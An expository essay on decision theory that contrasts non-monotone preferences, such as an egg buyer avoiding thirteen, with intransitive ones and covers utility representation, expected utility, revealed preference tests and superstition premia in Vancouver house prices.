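# Non-monotone and intransitive preferences, and whether they can be modelled coherently

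## Preferences, utility functions and the assumptions behind them

Decision theorists describe an agent by its preferences, or how it ranks options against one another. Where they can, they represent this ranking with a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. The consumer in introductory textbooks always wants more and can rank all options from worst to best. Two examples depart from this description. One person likes eggs and is glad of any number except thirteen, which she thinks is unlucky, so she would rather have twelve. Another person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function can still represent the first person's preferences by assigning thirteen eggs a lower number than twelve, but no utility function can represent the second person's.

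Her preference is non-monotone because she ranks some larger quantity of a good below a smaller one. His is cyclic, the simplest form of intransitivity. These are different properties by definition, though people often confuse them.

### What the terms mean

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) introduce preferences through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent answers that it prefers x, prefers y, or regards them as equally desirable. The answers don't include the strength of a preference, so "I slightly prefer x" and "I love x and hate y" count as the same reply. They also don't include reasons, so an agent who dislikes having thirteen eggs out of superstition gives the same answer as one whose refrigerator is too small.

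All the definitions start from one relation, "x is at least as good as y", written x ≽ y.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference, x ≻ y | x is at least as good as y, and y is not at least as good as x | She would rather have tea than coffee |
| Indifference, x ∼ y | Each is at least as good as the other | Two identical cartons of eggs |
| Completeness | Of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other | Someone with no answer at all to "law or music?" violates it |
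| Transitivity | If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z | Tea at least as good as coffee, coffee as water, hence tea as water |
| Acyclicity | No chain of strict preferences returns to its start | Tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea violates it |
| Monotonicity | More of a good is never worse | Wanting twelve eggs rather than thirteen violates it |
| Continuity | If every option in a sequence is at least as good as y, or every one at most as good, the same holds of the option on which the sequence closes in | If every amount of wine above a litre is at least as good as a cake, so is exactly a litre |

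Monotonicity concerns what the agent wants, so an observer testing for it has to know what the options contain, and in particular which holds more eggs. An observer can test for transitivity even if the options are only labelled A, B and C, because it concerns whether the agent's comparisons are consistent with one another.

An agent can therefore have either property without the other. The egg buyer's preferences are transitive but not monotone. For the reverse case, take three baskets: three eggs and one loaf, two eggs and two loaves, and one egg and three loaves. No basket holds at least as much of everything as another, so an agent can prefer them in a circle and still never turn down more of a good. With a single good, such as eggs, circular preferences must also be non-monotone, because at least one step of the circle favours the smaller number. Non-monotone preferences still need not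 be circular, but this one-way link may explain some of the confusion.

Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines someone allocating funds who thinks $1,000 is about right and likes a sum less the further it is from $1,000 in either direction. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between either of them and $1,080. Indifference is therefore not transitive, although the strict preferences contain no cycle. The peak at $1,000 makes the preference non-monotone, but the intransitivity comes from the person's limited ability to discriminate between sums. A funder who ranked every sum by its distance from $1,000 would have the same peak and a transitive order.

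### Scoring the options

Suppose there are finitely many options and the preference is complete and transitive. Let u(x) be the number of options that x beats (those y with x ≻ y). If x ≻ y, then by transitivity x beats everything that y beats, and it also beats y, so u(x) is at least u(y) + 1. If x ∼ y, the two beat exactly the same options, so u(x) = u(y). By completeness, these cases cover every pair, so the order of the numbers matches the order of the options. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the same result by assigning 1 to the worst options, removing them, assigning 2 to the worst of those left, and continuing until no options remain.

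When the options are infinite in number but one can still write them in a list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, simple counting breaks down, because an option may beat infinitely many others. A weighted count repairs it. Let

u(x) = the sum of 2^(−k) over all k for which x ≻ x_k.

The weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so the sum is always finite. If x ≻ y and y is mth in the list, the sum for x contains every term in the sum for y plus 2^(−m), so u(x) > u(y). Indifferent options are again preferred to the same options, so their sums are equal. Fishburn instead proves the theorem by taking the options one at a time and fitting each new one into a gap between the numbers already assigned.

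An exercise in Osborne and Rubinstein illustrates the formula with a non-monotone preference. An individual ranks every even number above every odd one, and within each group prefers the larger. With the positive integers listed in their usual order, 1 ranks above nothing and scores 0, 3 scores 1/2, and 5 scores 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The scores of the odd numbers climb towards 2/3 without reaching it. The number 2 ranks above all the odd numbers and scores exactly 2/3, while 4 scores 2/3 + 1/4 = 11/12. No utility function for this preference can take only whole-number values, because infinitely many odd numbers must have scores between those of the numbers 1 and 2.

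The most important options below are counts of a good, which can be listed as 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every complete and transitive preference over counts therefore has a utility function, whatever its shape.

No utility function can represent a strict cycle. If u represented the preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, then u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because u(A) cannot exceed itself. The counting rule gives all three options a score of 1, since each beats exactly one other, and so wrongly represents the agent as indifferent among them.

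Using a weaker numerical representation does not solve the problem either. A one-way score gives the higher number to the preferred option but allows unequal numbers where the agent has no preference. For a countable set of options, such a score exists exactly when the strict preferences contain no cycle, a result Fishburn sets as an exercise. Fishburn's funder therefore has one, but the person with cyclic preferences does not. In *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, Gorno and Monteiro (2026) also require indifferent options to get equal numbers, while still allowing some pairs to go uncompared. On a countable set, such a score exists if and only if no chain of "at least as good as" comparisons returns to its start with a strict preference along the way. The funder's preferences fail this test because $955 ≻ $950 ∼ $1,080 ∼ $955.

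### Transitive preferences with no utility function

It would be convenient if "has no utility function" meant the same as "is intransitive". It does not, once the options form a continuum.

The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order, which ranks pairs of quantities the way a dictionary ranks words. Suppose each option is an amount of bread and an amount of wine, each anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent prefers the option with more bread, however small the difference, and compares the wine only if the amounts of bread are equal. This preference is complete, transitive and monotone, since more of either good is always better, but no utility function represents it. Osborne and Rubinstein credit this result to the economist Gérard Debreu.

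Suppose some utility function u represented these preferences. For each amount of bread t between 0 and 1, the agent prefers (t, 1) to (t, 0), so the numbers between u(t, 0) and u(t, 1) form a non-empty interval. If t′ is larger than t, the agent prefers (t′, 0) to (t, 1), so the interval for t′ lies wholly above the interval for t. Since no two intervals overlap, each must contain a different fraction. That would require a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1, which is impossible because the fractions can be listed and those real numbers cannot. So no such u exists. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* uses only two values of the second coordinate, which is all the argument needs.

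A priority rule does not by itself rule out a utility function. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 scores the seats from 1 to 2,000. The bread-and-wine preference has no utility function because it would need more separate jumps than the real line can hold. Fishburn states the general condition that a complete and transitive preference has a utility function if and only if some countable set of options is dense in the order, roughly meaning that whenever the agent prefers one option to another, a member of the set lies between them or is one of them.

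Debreu's theorem of 1954 gives a condition that is easier to recognise. On a space such as the bundles of finitely many goods, a complete, transitive and continuous preference has a continuous utility function. The lexicographic order is not continuous. Every bundle with no wine and slightly more than half a unit of bread is preferred to the bundle (1/2, 1), but the ranking reverses when the extra bread shrinks to nothing. Debreu's theorem does not assume monotonicity. One of the theorems in Fishburn does, separately from the ordering, but as a convenience of the proof, where it helps to establish that a suitable countable set exists. Monotonicity is not necessary for a utility function, since the egg buyer has one without it, nor is it sufficient, since the lexicographic agent is monotone and has none.

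Preferences over a single good can also lack a utility function if its quantity varies continuously. Fishburn ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. Each positive x then sits immediately above −x, and there are again too many such jumps for a real-valued function to represent. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks had overlooked this problem, and named Fama and Miller, who claimed that comparability and transitivity were enough to guarantee a utility function.

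In 2021 Phil Price argued on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog that choosing the best of several options requires placing them on a single preference scale, and he called this a tautology. A commenter named Carlos gave two counterexamples. In the first, an agent prefers A to each of B, C and D, but prefers B to C, C to D and D to B. The agent has a clear favourite, but no scale fits its preferences because those among B, C and D form a cycle. The second was the lexicographic order on the plane. Price conceded that his claim was "not a tautology after all", then had second thoughts, and finally granted that he could not write the required function of one option, only a function that takes two options and returns the winner. That is a much weaker claim, because a function of two options can represent a cycle as well as an order.

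The cyclic preferences are harder to represent than the lexicographic ones. An agent with lexicographic preferences can still score each option with a pair of numbers and compare the pairs in dictionary order. But a cycle of strict preferences cannot be represented on any scale where "higher than" is transitive, whether the points on the scale are numbers, pairs of numbers or anything else.

### Utility for gambles

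The utility functions so far are ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. If u represents a preference, then so does any transformation of u that preserves the order of its values. For example, if an agent ranks three prizes from worst to best, the utilities 0, 1 and 2 represent that ranking as well as 0, 1 and 10 do.

This freedom disappears when the numbers also have to predict choices between gambles. Offer the agent either the middling prize for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. With utilities 0, 1 and 2, the gamble has an average utility of 1 and the agent is indifferent. With 0, 1 and 10 the average is 5 and the agent takes the gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s when an agent ranks gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes. Their utilities allow only a change of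 zero point and of unit, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the usual modern statement the agent has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: it can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: if gamble p is at least as good as q, and q as r, then p is at least as good as r.
3. Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r, with the right probabilities, is exactly as good as q.
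4. Independence: its ranking of p and q stays the same when it faces instead, say, a 40% chance of p or a 40% chance of q, with the same third gamble filling the other 60% in both cases.

The last two add substantially to the idea of an order. Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) drops continuity, keeps a generalised form of independence, and proves that sequences of numbers, compared in dictionary order, then replace the single utility number. The lexicographic order therefore has a counterpart among gambles.

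None of the four axioms concerns the quantity of a good. They treat outcomes only as labels, so an agent can rank "thirteen eggs" anywhere. Decision theorists sometimes use the word "monotonicity" for a different property, which follows from the axioms. An agent has this property if, between two gambles over the same two prizes, it prefers the one with the higher chance of the prize it likes better. The egg buyer has it too, since between gambles that yield either twelve eggs or thirteen, she takes the one more likely to yield twelve.

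## Why avoiding thirteen is compatible with a utility function

The egg buyer who avoids thirteen can have a very simple utility function. Let u(n) = n for every count n except thirteen, and let u(13) = 10.5. From worse to better, the counts around thirteen then run

10, 13, 11, 12, 14,

with utilities 10, 10.5, 11, 12 and 14. Everywhere else the order is the usual one. She would rather have eleven eggs than thirteen, but she would still take thirteen over ten.

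By construction, she finds n at least as good as m exactly when u(n) ≥ u(m). Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so she can compare any two counts. If u(n) ≥ u(m) and u(m) ≥ u(k), then u(n) ≥ u(k), so her preference is transitive. Neither step depends on the shape of u. Her order is the usual order of counts with thirteen moved two places back.

When she chooses only among guaranteed numbers of eggs, the figure 10.5 is arbitrary, since any number strictly between 10 and 11 would give the same order. Her preferences over gambles determine the exact value. With u(13) = 10.5, she is indifferent between thirteen eggs and an even chance of ten or eleven, and also between thirteen eggs and a gamble with a 1/8 chance of fourteen and a 7/8 chance of ten.

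The same order can come from a belief instead of a taste. She may value the eggs themselves at 13 and believe that holding thirteen brings a 1% chance of a misfortune that would lower her utility by 250 units, an expected loss of 2.5. If evidence corrected the belief, she would rank thirteen in its usual place, but her present ranking is consistent either way.

Another agent likes even numbers. His utility for n items is n + 2 when n is even and n when n is odd, so his order from worst to best begins 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6. The extra 2 for an even number makes up for one missing item but not for three, so he prefers eight items to nine (utility 10 against 9) but eleven to eight (11 against 10).

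A fixed bonus cannot represent the individual from the earlier exercise, who ranks every even count above every odd one, because some odd count will exceed any bonus. The weighted sum did represent him, and so does a simpler bounded function:

u(n) = n/(n + 1) for odd n, and u(n) = 1 + n/(n + 1) for even n.

The odd counts 1, 3 and 5 have utilities 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6, and no odd count reaches 1. The even counts 0, 2 and 4 have utilities 1, 5/3 and 9/5, and no even count reaches 2. Because zero eggs has utility 1, this agent prefers having no eggs to having a million and one.

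### What changes when more can be worse

Without monotonicity, the familiar rule of adding units until the next one is not worth having can miss the best count. If the egg buyer has twelve eggs, one more is worth 10.5 − 12 = −1.5 to her, and two more are worth 14 − 12 = +2. If she follows the rule, she stops at twelve even when fourteen are available. The man who likes even numbers does worse. From any even count, the next unit is worth −1 to him and the one after it +3, so if he starts with nothing he never takes anything. The rule is reliable only when utility, once it stops rising, never rises again. Both agents can avoid this problem by considering two units at a time.

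The same dip appears when the number of eggs falls. If the egg buyer has fourteen eggs, she loses 3.5 units of utility by breaking one but only 2 by breaking two.

Her attitude to risk also seems to change with the number of eggs. An even chance of twelve or fourteen eggs has an expected utility of 13, so she prefers it to thirteen eggs for certain, which have a utility of 10.5. This looks like a love of risk. But an even chance of eleven or thirteen has an expected utility of 10.75, so she prefers twelve for certain, which looks like caution. At counts well away from thirteen she is neutral, so an even chance of five or seven is as good to her as six for certain.

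We can infer little from these reversals about how she feels about risk. She likes both twelve and fourteen better than thirteen, so any gamble between them beats thirteen, whatever numbers represent her preferences. She also prefers an equal chance of eleven or twelve to a certain thirteen, although the gamble is sure to give her fewer eggs. Her utility function over quantities curves around thirteen because she dislikes that particular outcome, although economists often read such curvature as an attitude to risk.

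Suppose every egg costs p dollars, however many she buys, and a dollar is worth one unit of utility to her, so she chooses n to maximise u(n) − pn. She will then never choose thirteen, whatever the price. The average of u(n) − pn at twelve and fourteen is 13 − 13p, which is 2.5 more than its value at thirteen, 10.5 − 13p, so either twelve or fourteen must be better than thirteen. On a graph of utility against quantity, the point for thirteen lies below the straight line joining the points for twelve and fourteen.

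At any positive price, this agent would never buy thirteen eggs, simply because twelve are both better and cheaper. The graph is useful because it also covers a milder case. If u(13) were 12.5, she would like thirteen better than twelve, but she would buy the thirteenth egg only at a price of 0.5 or less, and she would stop at thirteen only if the price were at least 1.5. No price meets both conditions, so she would never buy exactly thirteen even though her preference is monotone. The fact that she never buys thirteen eggs therefore doesn't show that she dislikes the number.

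### Throwing the thirteenth egg away

Economists often defend monotonicity by assuming free disposal: an agent who has too much of something can throw the excess away at no cost. An agent who receives n units can then end up with any smaller number, so the value of receiving n is

V(n) = the maximum of u(m) over all m ≤ n.

A larger n only adds options, so V never falls. For the egg buyer, V(12) = 12, V(13) = 12 and V(14) = 14. If someone hands her thirteen eggs, she discards one and is as well off as with twelve.

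Her taste has not changed. The function u ranks the counts she might end up with, and V ranks the counts she might receive. V is monotone only in the weak sense that more is never worse, because the thirteenth egg adds nothing. She still stops at twelve if she accepts an egg only when it makes her strictly better off, but if she also accepts eggs that make no difference, she takes the thirteenth and goes on to fourteen.

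This works only if she loses no utility by throwing an egg away. If she loses c units, receiving thirteen is worth the larger of 10.5 and 12 − c, which is less than 12 for any c above zero, so she still prefers to receive twelve. Once c exceeds 1.5, she keeps the thirteenth egg.

Many things that people count are difficult or impossible to dispose of. Parents who would rather not have thirteen children cannot discard one. A host with thirteen guests would insult whichever one she sent home, and might find it easier to invite a fourteenth. If the dinner had the same utilities as the eggs and the extra invitation reduced her utility by less than 2, she would prefer thirteen acceptances to twelve. The owner of a thirteen-storey building cannot cheaply remove a storey, but he can number the floors so that none is called the thirteenth. This solves the problem if tenants dislike the label, but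 not if they dislike the number of storeys.

### Satiation, single peaks and pairs

Several other preferences resemble the avoidance of thirteen, and free disposal makes some of them look even more alike. A satiated agent gains nothing from units beyond a certain point. A single-peaked agent has an ideal count and likes other counts less the further they are from it on either side. Someone who buys shoes one at a time, alternating left and right, gains only when she completes a pair. The table gives each agent's utilities for 11, 12, 13 and 14 units, before and after free disposal.

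| Agent | u(n) | Utilities of 11, 12, 13, 14 | With free disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids thirteen | n, except u(13) = 10.5 | 11, 12, 10.5, 14 | 11, 12, 12, 14 |
| Likes even numbers | n + 2 if even, n if odd | 11, 14, 13, 16 | 12, 14, 14, 16 |
| Single-peaked at twelve | minus the distance from 12 | −1, 0, −1, −2 | −1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Satiated at twelve | n up to 12, then 12 | 11, 12, 12, 12 | 11, 12, 12, 12 |
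| Needs pairs | number of complete pairs | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 6, 7 |

Of the five agents, only the satiated agent and the shoe buyer have monotone preferences, since an extra unit never harms them. Free disposal makes the single-peaked agent's preference the same as the satiated agent's, because he can discard any units beyond twelve. It also gives the man who likes even numbers the same order over counts received as the shoe buyer, so nobody can tell from his choices among counts whether he is superstitious or needs shoes in pairs.

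Utility can also dip for practical reasons, without any superstition. If each shoe the buyer stores takes up cupboard space that she values at a tenth of a pair, an unpaired shoe makes her strictly worse off. The same is true of tyres needed in fours and chairs needed in sixes.

The egg buyer's preference also differs in shape from a single-peaked one, which never rises again after its peak. Hers falls at thirteen and then rises without limit. This difference affects whether an observer can detect her preference.

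### What her purchases can reveal

Revealed preference theorists ask what preferences could have produced a consumer's purchases. Their data are a finite list of prices and the bundles she bought at those prices. If she bought x when she could have afforded y, she has revealed that x is at least as good as y. If y cost less than x, she has revealed that she strictly prefers x.

Inferring a strict preference requires local non-satiation, the assumption that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. If y cost less than x, the consumer could also have afforded a bundle close to y that she liked better than y, and she still chose x. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the theory has no content without some restriction of this kind. A consumer who is indifferent among all bundles might buy anything, so a constant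 utility function fits every possible dataset.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start with a strict preference along the way. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that some locally non-satiated preference fits a dataset if and only if the dataset satisfies GARP, and that a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function then fits it too. Under a concave function, a blend of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their values, so the function cannot have dips like the one at thirteen.

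The proof shows where the dips go. If the data satisfy GARP, one can find a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each observation t such that, for every pair of observations s and t,

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λᵗ converts money into utility. The theorist then defines the utility of any bundle x as the smallest, over all t, of

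uᵗ + λᵗ × (cost of x at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

Prices are positive, so each of these expressions increases with the quantity of every good, and so does the smallest of them. The construction therefore always produces an increasing function, whatever the consumer's actual preferences are. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, says the theorem's best-known implication is that, with linear budgets, the hypothesis of an increasing concave utility has the same empirical content as the seemingly much weaker hypothesis of local non-satiation.

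The egg buyer can pass the test because she also likes money. Suppose eggs cost a dollar each and a dollar is now worth half a unit of utility to her. With $12 she buys twelve eggs. With $13 she again buys twelve and keeps a dollar, for a total of 12.5, because thirteen eggs would give her only 10.5. With $14 she buys fourteen. An observer can explain all three purchases by supposing that she values an egg and a dollar equally, so every way of dividing her money is equally good. On this account she has no aversion to thirteen eggs and merely happened not to buy them. More purchases might rule out this explanation, but her revealed preferences cannot form a forbidden chain, because she could have bought any cheaper bundle and kept the difference. Afriat's theorem therefore guarantees that some increasing utility function will always fit.

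Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, prove a result of this kind for goods sold only in whole units, even when the observer doesn't see how the consumer uses the rest of her money. They assume that her overall satisfaction increases with the value she gets from the observed goods and with the amount of at least one divisible good. They do not assume that the value of the observed goods increases with quantity. She never buys a bundle when a cheaper one is at least as good, because she could buy the cheaper one and spend the difference on the divisible good. Her purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and Afriat's theorem supplies an increasing concave function that fits them. GARP thus remains a valid test of consistency, but purchases of this kind can never reveal an aversion to thirteen.

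If all goods come in whole units and leftover money is useless, even a consumer who always wants more can violate GARP. Local non-satiation no longer makes sense, because different counts of eggs are at least one egg apart. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah give an example with two goods and a buyer who cares only about the total number of items. At prices of 3 and 2 she buys one unit of the first good, and at prices of 2 and 3 she buys one unit of the second. Each time she could have bought the other good for 2 instead of paying 3, but the spare dollar would not have bought her anything else.

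*Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (Forges and Iehlé, 2013) replaces GARP with weaker conditions for this setting. One is necessary and sufficient for a utility function that rises whenever the consumer gets more of every good. A stricter one is necessary and sufficient for a function that rises whenever she gets more of any good. The paper also gives a pair of purchases that meets the first condition but not the stricter one. At prices of 1 and 3.2, a consumer buys 5 units of one good and 4 of the other. At prices of 3 and 2, she buys 7 and 3. She could have afforded either bundle on both occasions, so she must be indifferent between them. But on the first occasion she could also have afforded 8 and 3, for 17.6 out of the 17.8 she spent. If she had liked that better than 7 and 3, she would have bought it instead of 5 and 4. The eighth unit would therefore have done her no good. The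 purchases do not show whether it would have harmed her, as a thirteenth egg harms the egg buyer, or made no difference.

Both approaches usually take a consumer's income to be whatever she spent, which Echenique describes as sometimes questionable. This assumption can hide the egg buyer's avoidance of thirteen. Suppose she has $13, eggs cost a dollar each and there is nothing else to spend money on. She buys twelve. Anyone who knows she has a dollar left can see that she turned down a thirteenth egg even though she had no other use for the money. But a record of only the price and the purchase looks the same as that of someone who had $12. Forges and Iehlé allow for unspent money, but because they assume that more is better, they allow only amounts too small to buy one more unit of every good.

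An experimenter can find the dip far more easily by offering whole cartons instead of using constant prices. If the egg buyer can choose between a free carton of twelve and a free carton of thirteen, she takes the twelve. If she would also pay a cent to get the smaller carton, she is not merely indifferent, and a single choice is enough to show that her preferences are not monotone.

Free cartons can also test for convexity, the assumption that a blend of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, note that linear budgets can never separate convex preferences from others, whereas nonlinear budgets can. They give a condition for deciding whether a set of known comparisons fits any convex preference. In outline, if a preference is convex, no blend of the options on a finite menu can be worse than the worst option on it. A menu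 therefore fails the test if every option on it is known to beat some blend, or to beat something known to be at least as good as some blend. Quah and Tang prove that a convex preference fits the comparisons exactly when every finite menu passes.

The egg buyer's preferences are not convex. If egg counts are treated as points on a line, thirteen is the blend halfway between twelve and fourteen, and she prefers both of them to it. Convex preferences would rank thirteen at least as high as the less preferred of the two. A single-peaked agent's preferences are convex, because a blend of two counts is never further from his ideal than the further of the two. He would also refuse a larger free carton if it took him past his ideal, so his preferences, like hers, are not monotone.

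There is also a test of single-peaked preferences designed for constant trade-offs. Seror (2024), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, studies survey respondents who have an ideal answer to each question. Without monotonicity, a constant utility function would fit any choices, so Seror replaces monotonicity with a requirement about direction. At each observed choice, utility must not fall in any coordinate as the answer moves towards the ideal point, and it must rise overall. In the experiment, 469 French respondents answered two questions about policy priorities, first freely and then under 19 constraints that forced them to trade one answer off against the other. The constraints started from different corners of the answer scale, so respondents approached their ideal point from several sides. On average, a single ideal point could account for 82% of a respondent's constrained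 answers. Every single-peaked preference meets the requirement, but others may too, so this figure does not prove that the respondents' preferences were single-peaked.

He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, show how to run Seror's exact test quickly. A naive search would check every combination of directions in which the ideal point might lie, which is 524,288 combinations for 19 rounds. He and Hu prove that, with two questions, at most 114 of these combinations matter for ideal points that differ from every observed answer. Each ideal point that matches an observed answer takes one check. Finding the largest consistent share of a respondent's answers, the measure behind the 82%, remains computationally hard in general. Neither method would suit the egg buyer, whose utility rises again at fourteen.

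### When no sum of money is enough

So far, enough money would make the egg buyer as happy with thirteen eggs as with twelve. Another buyer might refuse thirteen eggs whatever sum came with them. Finite utilities can represent her preference too, as long as thirteen eggs plus any sum have a lower utility than twelve eggs alone, so she does not need an infinitely low utility for thirteen.

Finite utilities can represent the preferences of someone who avoids thirteen eggs, as long as her options are certain. Describe each option as n eggs and m dollars, and suppose she ranks every option with thirteen eggs below every option without. Let w = n + m, and give an option the utility w/(1 + w) if it has thirteen eggs and 1 + w/(1 + w) if it does not. Options with thirteen eggs then always have a utility below 1, however large m is, and all other options have a utility of at least 1. Within each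 group she still prefers more money. The bounded function for even and odd counts worked in the same way.

Gambles are harder because it matters how much risk of thirteen she will accept. Suppose she prefers fourteen eggs to twelve, but prefers a certain twelve to any gamble that gives thirteen with probability ε > 0 and fourteen otherwise. This violates the continuity axiom, which requires some mixture of fourteen and thirteen to be exactly as good as twelve. If ε is zero, she gets fourteen for certain, which she prefers to twelve, but if ε is any larger, she prefers twelve.

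No expected utility function can represent this. It would have to satisfy (1 − ε)u(14) + εu(13) < u(12) for every positive ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the left side approaches u(14), so u(14) could not be greater than u(12), which contradicts her preference for fourteen over twelve.

She can refuse every sum of money offered for a certain thirteen and still accept a small risk of it. Suppose u(13) is −1,000,000, the other counts have their usual utilities, and no sum of money can add more than 100. No payment can then compensate her for a certain thirteen. But she will accept the gamble between fourteen and thirteen as long as 14(1 − ε) − 1,000,000ε is at least 12, which allows ε, the chance of thirteen, to be up to about one in 500,000. She is very averse to thirteen, but her preferences satisfy continuity and all the other axioms.

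The agent who refuses every risk can still have a consistent ranking if she uses two numbers and compares them in dictionary order. She prefers the gamble with the smaller chance of ending up with thirteen, and compares the expected utility of everything else only when those chances are equal. Her preference is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. But she would give up a thousand eggs to reduce the chance of thirteen from two in a billion to one in a billion.

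## Evidence that people sometimes value fewer items more

Like the hypothetical egg buyer, real shoppers sometimes prefer fewer items. Lauren Block and Thomas Kramer, in *The Effect of Superstitious Beliefs on Performance Expectations* (2009), found that Taiwanese consumers favoured a pack of eight tennis balls over a pack of ten. In Chinese, the word for eight sounds like the word for prosperity.

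A consumer who prefers the smaller pack has u(8) > u(10), so her preference is not monotone. The comparison does not show where she would rank nine balls, or how many more than ten a pack would need for her to prefer it to the pack of eight.

Free disposal complicates the case, because a buyer who took ten balls could give two away and own eight. If she only wanted to own eight, the larger pack would be at least as good, unless giving balls away had some drawback for her. So she may consider it lucky to buy eight, regardless of how many she ends up with. In that case, she treats eight partly as a label on the pack and not only as a quantity of balls.

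Much of the evidence on lucky numbers concerns numbers used only as labels, such as addresses, rather than counts. Someone who prefers number 8 to number 10 on the same street gets one house either way, so her preference is neither monotone nor non-monotone in the sense used here. House sales are still informative, because they show how much people will pay for a number as such, and because economists analyse them with a method that also works for counts.

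### What a digit adds to the price of a house

Fortin, Hill and Huang (2012), in *Superstition in the Housing Market*, analysed 116,939 sales of single-family houses in Greater Vancouver between January 2000 and May 2005. They used a hedonic regression, which splits the price of a house into contributions from its features. In simplified form,

ln(price) = a + b₁ × floor area + b₂ × bathrooms + … + d₀ × [last digit is 0] + … + d₉ × [last digit is 9] + error.

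Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the price, a coefficient of 0.02 means a price about 2% higher. Every house number has exactly one last digit, so the analyst has to leave one digit out as the baseline, and the other nine coefficients measure differences from that baseline. The estimates below use four as the baseline and control for the building and the month of sale, but not yet for location.

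| Last digit | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price relative to a final 4 | 0 | +1.7% | +1.9% | +2.4% | +2.6% | +2.7% | +3.0% | +4.3% | +4.5% | +6.5% |

Four and eight are the only digits whose effect differs significantly from that of every other digit. An analyst who had entered the last digit as a single linear variable would have missed this. An equally weighted straight line through the ten estimates rises by about 0.1% per digit, which puts a final eight only 0.4% above a final four.

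Houses with different numbers may also differ in location, so Fortin and colleagues next compared houses on the same street and in the same census tract, using 6,100 indicators for streets and 363 for tracts. Across the whole city, the effects shrank to −0.2% for a final four and +0.8% for a final eight. This average combines neighbourhoods where many buyers care about the numbers with others where few do, so they then estimated separate effects for tracts where more than 18% of residents were ethnic Chinese, the average for Greater Vancouver. In those tracts, a final four lowered the price by 2.2% and a final eight raised it by 2.5%. Elsewhere, neither digit had a detectable effect. On a house at the mean price of about 400,000 Canadian dollars, that is a loss of nearly $9,000 or a gain of $10,000.

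In the same data, houses with numbers ending in 13 sold for 2.8% less without controls for location and 0.1% less with them, and the second figure is indistinguishable from zero. It is based on 658 sales, so it is much less precise than the estimate for four.

A price premium doesn't directly measure utility, because it also depends on how many buyers want lucky houses and how many such houses there are. Suppose 10% of house numbers end in eight and 5% of buyers care. Those buyers can all get a lucky house without outbidding anyone, so there is no premium. Once they outnumber the lucky houses, they compete, and the premium jumps to the extra amount they are willing to pay. If they are all willing to pay the same, adding more of them doesn't raise it further. About 11% of Vancouver addresses ended in eight. When Fortin and colleagues varied the share of Chinese residents that defined a Chinese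 neighbourhood, the premium rose sharply as that share passed 11% and then stayed between 2% and 3%.

Resale also limits the premium. A trader who buys a house with a lucky number at the ordinary price P, from an owner who doesn't care about numbers, can sell it for P(1 + π) to a buyer who does. If she pays a fraction c of the sale price in commission, she makes a profit whenever (1 + π)(1 − c) is greater than 1, so competition among traders should keep the premium π to at most c/(1 − c). Commissions of 5% to 6% would allow a premium of 5.3% to 6.4%. Estate agents who trade on their own account pay only the other agent's half, which lowers the limit to roughly 3%. The estimate of 2.5% is just below this, so it may reflect the cost of trading houses, and the most superstitious buyers might be willing to pay far more.

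Some people avoid unlucky numbers in ways that don't show up in prices. Some homebuyers in Vancouver bought houses with addresses ending in four and then petitioned the city for a new number. Houses with addresses ending in four made up 3.9% of sales in tracts with a higher share of Chinese residents, compared with 7.4% elsewhere. In 2008, the suburb of Richmond adopted a policy of discouraging address changes requested because of superstition.

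Buyers may accept a higher price because of its digits, even though they get no more of the good. Coker (2012), in *‘Lucky’ numbers make for unlucky customers*, describes work by the economist Zili Yang, who calculated that an aversion to four and a liking for six and eight may lead Chinese consumers to overpay by as much as 1.4% of the country's gross domestic product.

### Giving every count its own coefficient

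The analyst can treat counts the way Fortin and colleagues treated digits. Suppose an experimenter repeatedly offers buyers like the one who avoids thirteen a choice between two free cartons of eggs. Real choices vary a little from one occasion to the next, so the analyst needs a model in which a better option is more likely to win but doesn't always do so. The most common is the logit model, in which

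P(n chosen over m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βₙ − βₘ))).

Here βₙ is the utility of n eggs, and each count has its own β. The larger the gap between two utilities, the closer the probability of choosing the higher-utility carton is to 1. If the gap is zero, each carton is chosen half the time.

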